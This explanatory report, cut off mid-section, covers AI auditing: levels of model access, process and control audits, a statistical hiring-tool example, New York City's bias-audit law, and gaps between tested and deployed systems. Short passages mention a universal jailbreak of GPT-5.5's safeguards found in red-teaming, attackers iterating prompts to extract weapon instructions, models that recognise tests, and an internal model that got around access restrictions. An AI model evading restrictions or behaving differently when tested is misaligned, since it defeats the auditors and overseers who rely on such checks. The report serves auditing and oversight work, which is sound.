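# Black-box and system-level auditing of AI: testing the model, its processes or its controls

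## What an AI audit can examine

In an AI audit, an auditor who is independent of the work examines an AI system or the organisation that builds or runs it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Other people then act on that conclusion, such as a regulator deciding whether a product is lawful or a company deciding whether to buy it. Assurance is the justified confidence they gain from the audit.

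Mökander (2023), in the review *Auditing of AI*, describes three older kinds of auditing. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing goes back to nineteenth-century British factories, where newly formed unions demanded better conditions. In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment in which the researcher varies one characteristic of otherwise similar people, such as their apparent race, and records how employers or landlords treat them. Financial and safety auditors check an organisation's claims about itself, usually with its cooperation, whereas audit studies tend to be adversarial. AI auditing draws on all three, which is probably one reason people often use the term to mean different things.

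### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic and independent process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the subject meets the audit criteria. Its guidance is meant for organisations of every size and type.

The subject of an audit may be a person, an organisation, a technical system or a combination of these, as Mökander notes. Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from published standards, laws and the organisation's own policies, among other sources, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Evidence is any data that support the existence or truth of something, from a measurement to a signed record. The conclusion is the result the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings.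 The criteria are often the weak part of an AI audit. Mökander reports the objection that, without agreed standards, outsiders can hardly check a company's claim that its system has passed an audit.

An audit differs from a developer's own evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it, and "verification" as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit may include both, but a developer that runs a benchmark on its own model and publishes the score has only evaluated it. The developer's staff may well know the model better than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal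 safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety issues before release that developers then addressed.

Auditors differ in how independent they are, though. ISO classes internal audits as first-party, audits by customers and other interested parties as second-party, and certification or regulatory audits as third-party. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board and is separate from the product and safety teams. Such a team's work can meet the definition of an audit if its members do not examine controls they recently helped to design. Outsiders still have less reason to rely on an internal audit than on an external one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes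 the low public credibility of internal audits partly to methods that differ between organisations and partly to results that are rarely shared outside the organisation.

### Three questions about a hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant, and recruiters interview those whose scores pass a cut-off. The developer trained the tool's model on records of past applicants. Auditors often examine such tools, and some places require them to be audited. Under a law that New York City enacted in 2021, employers may use AI in hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the previous year.

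An auditor can test whether the tool's model selects different groups of applicants at different rates. One method is to take a set of real applications and compare the share of each group that passes the cut-off. The auditor can also borrow the method of the audit study. Mökander recounts a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, similar except that some carried white-sounding names and others black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An auditor can submit similarly matched applications to the tool and compare the scores.

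An auditor can also examine the process behind the model, particularly how the developer chose and approved the training target and the data. The training target is what the model learns to predict. For a hiring tool, it might be whether a past recruiter hired the applicant, whether the person stayed for two years, or how a manager later rated them. A model that learns to predict past hiring decisions will tend to learn past recruiters' preferences too, including the kind that the résumé experiment exposed. The auditor reads design documents, inspects the data, and asks who approved the target and what else they considered.

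Some faults are visible only to an audit that examines the data a model is given, not just the model itself. Mökander retells a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because a vetting system that many recruiters used had a criminal offence on her file. A data-scraping program had merged her record with that of an offender who had the same name and postcode. An auditor who tested the scoring with made-up applicants would probably have missed the error, since the scoring could work as intended on a false record.

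The auditor can also ask whether anyone would notice and correct a future fault. This means examining controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. For the hiring tool, the controls might include a monthly report on selection rates, a rule that nobody changes the model without approval, a way for applicants to complain, and a named manager with the power to switch the tool off. The auditor looks for evidence that these exist and that people use them, such as last month's report and what the manager did about it.

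An auditor who gets a reassuring answer to one of these questions has learned little about the others. The tool may select men and women at the same rate in March even though the developer chose its target carelessly, and an update in April may change the rates when nobody is monitoring them. A company can also have good paperwork and failing controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach. It had still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

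### How deeply and how widely the auditor looks

AI audits differ in how much of the model's internals the auditor can see and in whether the auditor also examines the processes and controls around the model. Discussions of AI auditing often conflate these two choices.

The usual terms for an audit's depth come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels as follows.

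- With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, submits them and analyses the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also gets limited information about the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind an output or the activity of some internal units.
- With white-box access, the auditor sees everything in the model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the inputs or weights would alter a result. The auditor can also retrain the model as a test.

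Grey-box access takes many forms. One that is close to white-box access is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues also count seeing a model's intermediate reasoning steps as grey-box access, and they report that most third-party evaluators currently get black-box access.

An auditor with black-box access to the hiring tool sees its scores. With grey-box access, the auditor might see the probability the tool uses to compute each score, and so notice small differences between groups that rounding hides. With white-box access, the auditor could search the tool's internal activity for a signal that tracks an applicant's sex even when the application does not mention it.

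None of these levels of access includes design documents or conversations with engineers. Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for information about how a developer built a system and how people use it, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. They also set out which techniques each kind of access permits. An auditor with only white-box access can study the model's internal mechanisms and retrain it, but cannot assess the developer's methods or data. Outside-the-box access is enough to assess those methods and data, but on its own does not let the auditor query the model.

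So depth and breadth vary independently, and an auditor of the hiring tool could work in any cell of this grid.

| What the auditor examines | With black-box access to the model | With white-box access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Submit matched applications and compare the scores | Also search the internal activity for stand-ins for sex or race |
| Process | Read design documents, sample the training data, interview whoever approved the target | Also repeat part of the training, to check that the documents describe the model in use |
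| Controls | Feed the monitor a batch of skewed scores and see whether anyone responds | Also plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether the monitor catches it |

How deeply an auditor can inspect a model is partly independent of how much else the audit covers. A researcher can examine every part of a model with public weights without learning who approved it, and an auditor can spend a month interviewing staff without opening the model. But auditors can't properly examine processes or controls through queries alone, so a broad audit requires some outside-the-box access. Whether black-box access is enough for a rigorous examination of the model itself is disputed. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", by Casper and colleagues, suggests in its title that it is not.

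Mökander similarly distinguishes between narrow and broad conceptions of AI auditing. In a narrow audit, the auditor gives a system varied inputs and assesses the outputs, while in a broad one, the auditor assesses whether the provider's development processes and quality management are adequate. Researchers can do narrow audits without the provider's permission. These audits are well suited to finding unlawful discrimination, and researchers have used them on online advertising and autocomplete. A broad audit lets the auditor trace a fault to its source, such as unrepresentative training data or poor testing before release. Mökander considers the two compatible and wants auditors to include narrow tests in broad audits.

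The division is useful, but it combines choices that the grid separates. The "narrow" conception specifies both what the auditor examines (the model) and how deeply (from outside), so an auditor who retrains the hiring model to probe it fits neither conception well. The "broad" conception groups process with controls, although a developer can document every design decision and still have nobody monitoring the tool after launch.

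### Two meanings of "system-level"

The phrase "system-level audit" causes similar trouble, because authors use it for two different things.

Some audits examine a system, meaning the model plus the software and surroundings in which it works. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed such audits in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that examined how an AI system's parts fit with one another, with their environment or with other systems. They take aerospace as the example to follow, because its auditors are independent and external, follow a traceable process, and test for each fault at the level where it would occur. AI auditors often fail to do the last of these. Many of the 58 documents treat measurements of a model as measurements of a whole system; one claimed to audit systems that classify melanoma but reported only model-level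 metrics such as sensitivity. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% the full system. An auditor who tested only the hiring tool's model would not notice if the program that extracts text from CVs dropped employment dates, or if recruiters read only the first page of the ranking.

Other authors use "system level" to mean the safeguards around a model. Gomez and colleagues include access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of model weights at this level. They add a governance level for board oversight, release decisions and the escalation of problems.

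From here on, this report uses "system-level audit" in a sense close to this second one, to mean an examination of the technical and organisational arrangements around a model. It consists of control tests and process audits of how people designed, trained, evaluated and approved the model. It includes what Gomez and colleagues call governance. Testing the complete hiring product through its outputs doesn't count as a system-level audit, because it is still a black-box test even though it covers more than the model.

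### Auditing around and through the computer

Accountants faced an earlier version of this choice when their clients began to keep books by computer. They could audit "around the computer", which meant checking the output documents against the source documents, as the accountancy body CPA Ireland explains. Or they could audit "through" it, by testing the program. In *Auditing & EDP* (electronic data processing), a guide for American accountants, Gordon Davis (1968) avoided the phrase "around the computer" because it suggested that the auditor could ignore the machine and its controls. He still described the method, and drew the program as a black box whose workings the auditor infers from known inputs and results. He wrote that the method misses program errors that do not show up in the sampled output. An error listing can show that the program rejects a certain kind of bad entry, but not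 which checks are missing. The alternative was to run test data, a set of invented transactions, through the client's own program. In his payroll example, six transactions were enough to test how the program handled changes to an hourly wage, including one with a rate above the permitted $10. By the early 1980s, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) wrote in introducing a bibliography on the subject that auditing around the computer was no longer viable in many cases.

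The old terms do not correspond exactly to the new ones. Accountants classed running test data through a payroll program as auditing through the computer, but it would now be called a black-box test, because the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. The auditor also needed the client's documentation to work out which transactions to invent, which would now be called outside-the-box access.

Test data had another limitation, which Davis called the problem of the program. The test shows how a program behaves on the day of the test, but the auditor's conclusion covers a whole year, during which the client may have changed the program. One remedy was to examine the client's controls over program changes. Van den Heuvel's *Evolution of IT auditing in a nutshell* describes how auditors also came to rely more on the client's internal controls, where these were effective, because the growing number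 of transactions made it impractical to verify each one. An auditor of the hiring tool faces the same problem each time the developer updates the model.

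## Testing a model through its outputs

An auditor who tests an AI model through its outputs works much like the auditor in Gordon Davis's payroll example, who can enter a single hourly wage above the limit to find out whether the program rejects it. But with a model, the auditor usually wants to know how often something happens across far more inputs than anyone could try. Most of the work is therefore choosing a sample and deciding what conclusions it supports.

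### From a claim to a conclusion

The auditor first states the claim in a form that could be shown false by the model's outputs. "The hiring tool is fair" is too vague to test, but "Among last year's applicants, the tool selected women at no less than 80% of the rate at which it selected men" is testable because it specifies the people, the outcome and the threshold. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write any such requirement as a function g of the model f, and call the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For the hiring claim, g(f) is 0.8 minus the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

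To use the notation, the auditor must choose between ideas of fairness that can conflict. A group requirement limits the gap between two groups' selection rates. An individual requirement is that similar applicants get similar scores. A tool can meet either requirement and break the other. Cen and Alur write the individual requirement as D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of applicants x and x′, where d is the difference between the applicants, D is the difference between their scores, and L sets how much the scores may differ for a given difference between applicants.

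Next comes the population of inputs, and this choice alone can reverse a result. Suppose the tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

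The tool selects women at a lower rate than men in each job but at a higher rate overall, because most women applied for the job where it selects a larger share of applicants. An auditor who pooled the records would report an accurate figure that hides the disadvantage to women applying to be engineers.

The auditor then collects or generates the inputs, runs the model on them and scores the outputs. Scoring is easy when a tool returns "interview" or "reject". It is harder when the model writes text, because a person or another model has to judge whether each answer counts as a failure. A grader that misses failures makes the model look safer than it is. Finally, the auditor uses the scored sample to infer something about the whole population.

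### Choosing the inputs

Records of real use come from real applicants, so they reflect the ways sex and race correlate with schools, postcodes and gaps in employment. But auditors usually need the employer's cooperation to get them, they describe the version of the tool that was running at the time, and they often omit the applicants' sex or race.

The auditor can use synthetic inputs to test situations that haven't come up yet, including before release, and can generate as many of them as the budget allows. But the resulting selection rates are for invented people. Whoever writes the generator decides how qualified the invented women are compared with the invented men, and that choice can determine the result before the test is run.

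Matched pairs avoid this by changing one trait and holding the rest fixed. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of Cen and Alur's paper, compares the method of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment to a black-box audit. Suppose an auditor submits 300 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and the tool decides 280 of them the same way both times. Only the other 20 pairs help show which sex the tool favours. If names made no systematic difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, and a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. So a fairly small test can show that a name affects the decision.

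An auditor can test a hiring tool by giving it two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's sex. This test can't show that sex makes no difference to who gets an interview. If the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, both copies lose the same number of points, and the test finds no difference. Yet the tool will select a smaller share of women if career gaps are more common among the women who apply than among the men. Records of real applications would reveal that disparity, but not its cause.

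In an adversarial search, the auditor looks for inputs that make the model fail, using each result to decide what to try next. This suits claims about the worst case, which Cen and Alur express as a limit on the model's maximum loss over some set of inputs. A single output that exceeds the limit refutes such a claim, but an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence for it, because a better searcher might have found a failure. The share of attempts that succeed also doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet the same failure. Choosing inputs adaptively can also help in ordinary statistical tests, where Cen and Alur expect it to catch more non-compliant models at the same rate of false alarms. A provider may want to cap the number of queries, since in theory someone with an unlimited number could reconstruct the model.

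### What 700 applications can show

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool obtains 700 real applications. The tool selected 120 of the 400 men (30%) and 66 of the 300 women (22%). The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73.

US federal agencies have long applied a four-fifths rule to such ratios. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intended it. The rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

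If the question is only what happened to these 700 people, the ratio is 0.73 and there is nothing to infer. But an auditor usually wants to say how the tool treats applicants in general, and another 700 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard way to measure this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/66 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.133.

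The natural logarithm of 0.73 is about −0.31, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.26, on either side of it. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 0.57 to 0.95.

The interval excludes 1, so the auditor has good evidence that the tool selects women at a lower rate. It includes 0.8, so the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths threshold. If the two rates stayed at 30% and 22%, the auditor would need about nine times as many applications, or about 6,300, before the whole interval fell below 0.8.

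### Who has to prove what

An auditor judging this evidence needs a rule for doubtful cases. Cen and Alur suggest taking one from hypothesis testing, in which a statistician starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

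If the requirement is a ratio of at least 0.8, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same 700 applications without either making a mistake. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies will pass it, because the evidence doesn't rule out a ratio of 0.8 or more. An auditor who presumes that it doesn't comply will fail it, because the evidence doesn't rule out a ratio below 0.8 either.

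The presumption also affects how much evidence a company will want to provide. If the employer had supplied only half the records, with the same selection rates, the interval would run from about 0.51 to 1.06, and the auditor could no longer even say that the rates differ. An employer therefore benefits from keeping the sample small under a presumption of compliance. Reversing the presumption gives the employer a reason to produce enough data to show that the tool complies. Cen and Alur suggest shifting the burden to the provider where the auditor's burden would otherwise be too great, though they don't say that one presumption is always right.

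Whoever sets up the test must also decide how many errors to tolerate. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags a compliant tool, and the true positive rate is the chance that it flags a non-compliant one. Suppose an auditor tests a tool on 400 men and 300 women, and reports a breach only when the whole 95% interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's lies below 0.8. If the true selection rates were 30% for men and 21% for women, a ratio of 0.70, the auditor would report a breach only about one time in six. Finding no breach with such a test is weak evidence of compliance, so the auditor should report how likely the test was to detect a breach along with the result.

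A statistical test can reject a null hypothesis at a chosen level of significance, but it can't confirm it. If an auditor takes compliance as the null hypothesis and the tool does comply, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant finding of compliance. Cen and Alur raise this problem because New York City's law on hiring tools calls for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify which hypothesis the auditor should test.

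### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model. They reach this conclusion by considering what an auditor could learn from other kinds of access. An auditor can find missing or under-represented groups in the training data, and a bad objective in a description of the training procedure. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" in ranking posts, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify that choice. The model's architecture, without its weights, shows how the system's parts fit together.

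An auditor needs access to the trained model to learn how it behaves, because developers can get quite different models from the same data, training procedure or architecture. Queries are the weakest form of access, but they reveal less about trade secrets and personal data than stronger forms do. The auditor can also reuse a test after the developer changes the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

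Cen and Alur add that AI suits this kind of test better than people do. To test a firm's human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather them all and hand them a stack of applications, and the recruiters could behave better than usual. Cen and Alur go too far in saying that a model's test results, by contrast, are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, since some models can recognise a test and a company may run a different configuration for its customers.

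Cen and Alur also concede that outputs don't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and often don't show why an applicant was rejected or how a company could fix the problem. Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits, and Cen and Alur agree that it sometimes is. Cen and Alur differ mainly in starting from the least access that makes an audit informative and adding more when the claim requires it. For a claim about selection rates, they see no clear need for anything stronger than queries, provided the auditor knows what the real applicants are like.

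### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Selection rates of 20% or 30% are easy to estimate, but many claims about AI systems concern events that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. An auditor testing for such events may see no failures even in a long test.

Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen use ends in failure. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

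(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, there could still be as many as 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

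Imperfect grading raises the upper limit on the failure rate. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 1,000 trials with nothing flagged leave a limit of 0.6%. Padding a test with near-copies of the same prompt also raises the limit, because a thousand variations on fifty questions contain much less information than a thousand separate questions. A similar calculation applies when auditors sample records of a control, such as release approvals, and find no exceptions.

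The bound also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the same population of inputs that users will supply, and adversarial users break this assumption. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. An auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. An attacker keeps the prompts that come close and changes them until one works, and can then post that prompt online for thousands of others to copy. Those uses aren't independent, since one person's success makes everyone else's more likely. How often the model fails then depends on how hard people search and how quickly the developer responds, and the auditor's sample doesn't measure either. Adversarial testing is a better guide to this risk, but it doesn't give an upper bound equivalent to 3/n.

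### What New York City's bias audits calculate

The best-documented black-box test required by law is the annual bias audit of hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing its rate by the highest group's rate. In the 700-applicant example, men would have a ratio of 1 and women a ratio of 0.73. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the combinations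 of the two. The employer then publishes a summary.

The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require an employer to act if its audit suggests a disparate impact, although other laws still prohibit discrimination, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

Auditors must use historical data from the tool's use unless there isn't enough for a "statistically significant" audit, in which case they may use test data. The department has set no requirements for statistical significance or for test data. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must not use software to infer the sex or race of applicants who didn't state it. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers, even for different kinds of job, if it contributed its own data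 or is using the tool for the first time.

These rules leave out much of what an applicant might want to know. They don't require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy. The figures don't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The median is also an odd place to measure a scoring tool, since an employer may interview only the top tenth, and two groups that do equally well around the median can do very differently near the top. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't say whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision it feeds into. Pooling can hide differences between jobs, as in the warehouse and engineering example. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

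### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data was close to meaningless. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another every group had the same selection rate.

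Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. Suppose the hiring tool had also assessed 100 people who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 66 of 400 women, or 16.5%. If it selected them all, it would have selected 166 of 400, or 41.5%. With men's rate fixed at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38, a wider range than the one from sampling error.

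This method put the lower limit below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the real audits. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 70% figure is best read as a measure of how little the published numbers rule out, not as an estimate of how many tools are biased.

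Even without that adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, none of them in comparisons by sex alone. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and all their combinations has 23 groups, many of them small, and it compares each with whichever group happened to do best. Cen and Alur warn that testing several criteria at once makes false alarms more likely unless the auditor corrects for it. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator, and 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

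The reports often made it hard to tell what the auditor had tested. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. They also found different employers posting what looked like the same results, without explanation. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

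### How many employers complied

Most employers published no audit report. In *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Of the 25 audit reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report.

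These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may not be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the claim is true. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the absence of an audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

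Letting employers decide whether their tools are covered also makes the published results hard to generalise from. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is consistent with the finding that about half of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, because those reports contained about 30 ratios each. But an employer that expects a bad result has a strong incentive to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits may well come from the tools that look best.

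### Enforcement and the law's present state

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit examined an agency's processes and controls, and it included a small black-box test in which auditors called the city's 311 hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI Consulting, which performs such bias audits itself. The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so it could not learn much from how few it received.

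The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective".

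The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use a broader range of techniques, such as interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations before receiving a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. The largest gap therefore remains, which is that enforcement relies on complaints even though applicants who have seen no audit and no notice will rarely know they have anything to complain about.

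The law remains in force. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it as in effect since July 2023, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert of November 17, the law firm WilmerHale says that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Commissioner Sam Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

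Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal officials argued in a June memo that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. This puts the four-fifths rule's federal backing in some doubt, but it doesn't change what a New York bias audit has to calculate, because Local Law 144 never adopted the rule's 0.8 threshold.

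## Why a test result may not describe the system in use

A New York bias audit can be nearly a year old when someone applies for a job. Its figures describe how the tool will treat that applicant only if the employer still runs the tested model with the same settings, and the tool behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Even if this tool scores applicants fairly, the company may not hire fairly overall, because it may use a worse tool elsewhere.

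A simple scoring tool can easily meet these conditions. Meeting them is harder for large language models because companies change them often and keep many versions, and some models can detect when they are being tested rather than used normally.

### Correct about a part, wrong about the whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of what they call "abstraction error", in which a correct finding about one part of a system or company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

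Portfolio blindness means examining a company's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A leading AI company may have research models, previews for partners, versions retrained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff used an internal model that got around restrictions on what it could reach, which an audit of ChatGPT alone would not have found.

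Configuration drift is a gap between the set-up the auditor tested and the one people use. A company might leave the model unchanged but rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), loosen a filter, or connect the model to customers' email. An auditor who tested the model without email access has no evidence about what it does with other people's messages.

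Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions, each harmless on its own. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, since good controls can keep a system low-risk even if its model has worrying tendencies.

In a boundary mismatch, a company protects its public interface well but its model weights badly. The interface may check who users are, limit how much they can ask and watch for abuse, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the general public, may be a case of weak security behind a restricted release. Transformer's newsletter commentary *GPT-5.5 and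 the broken state of government evals* (2026) cites a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough for a model with dangerous capabilities.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important thing to examine, and relate every narrower finding to it. That is a lot to ask of most auditors, who can avoid abstraction errors more easily by making narrower claims. For example, "This version, with these settings, refused 98% of these requests" becomes an abstraction error only if somebody reads it as a statement about the company.

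### The safeguards of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards before launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, and AISI couldn't verify that the final set-up worked.

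OpenAI had also arranged for outside experts to attack the safeguards, and it reports that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that these campaigns had found and verified. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop known attacks, but weaker evidence that they stop new ones, since AISI had just found a new one in less than a working day. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, but accepted that the updated safeguards might well be robust and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts.

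The biology tests had a smaller gap of the same kind. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) between April 2 and 9, and both differed slightly from the model that OpenAI released. SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model. It also ran its tests with OpenAI's content filters switched off, which is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from it.

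Settings can change a score even when the weights stay fixed. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra parallel computation. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% when OpenAI excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.7%. OpenAI generally treats safety results for one as strong evidence about the other, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could matter.

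Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid, such as "while the filters stay as they were on April 20", and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as filters, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. Periodic deep examinations would be enough for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

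### Checking that it is the same model

A validity condition is useful only if someone can tell when it no longer holds. A customer who pays to use a model over the internet sees only its name and its answers. The provider could save money by serving a smaller model, or a "quantised" copy that stores each weight less precisely, for some or all requests.

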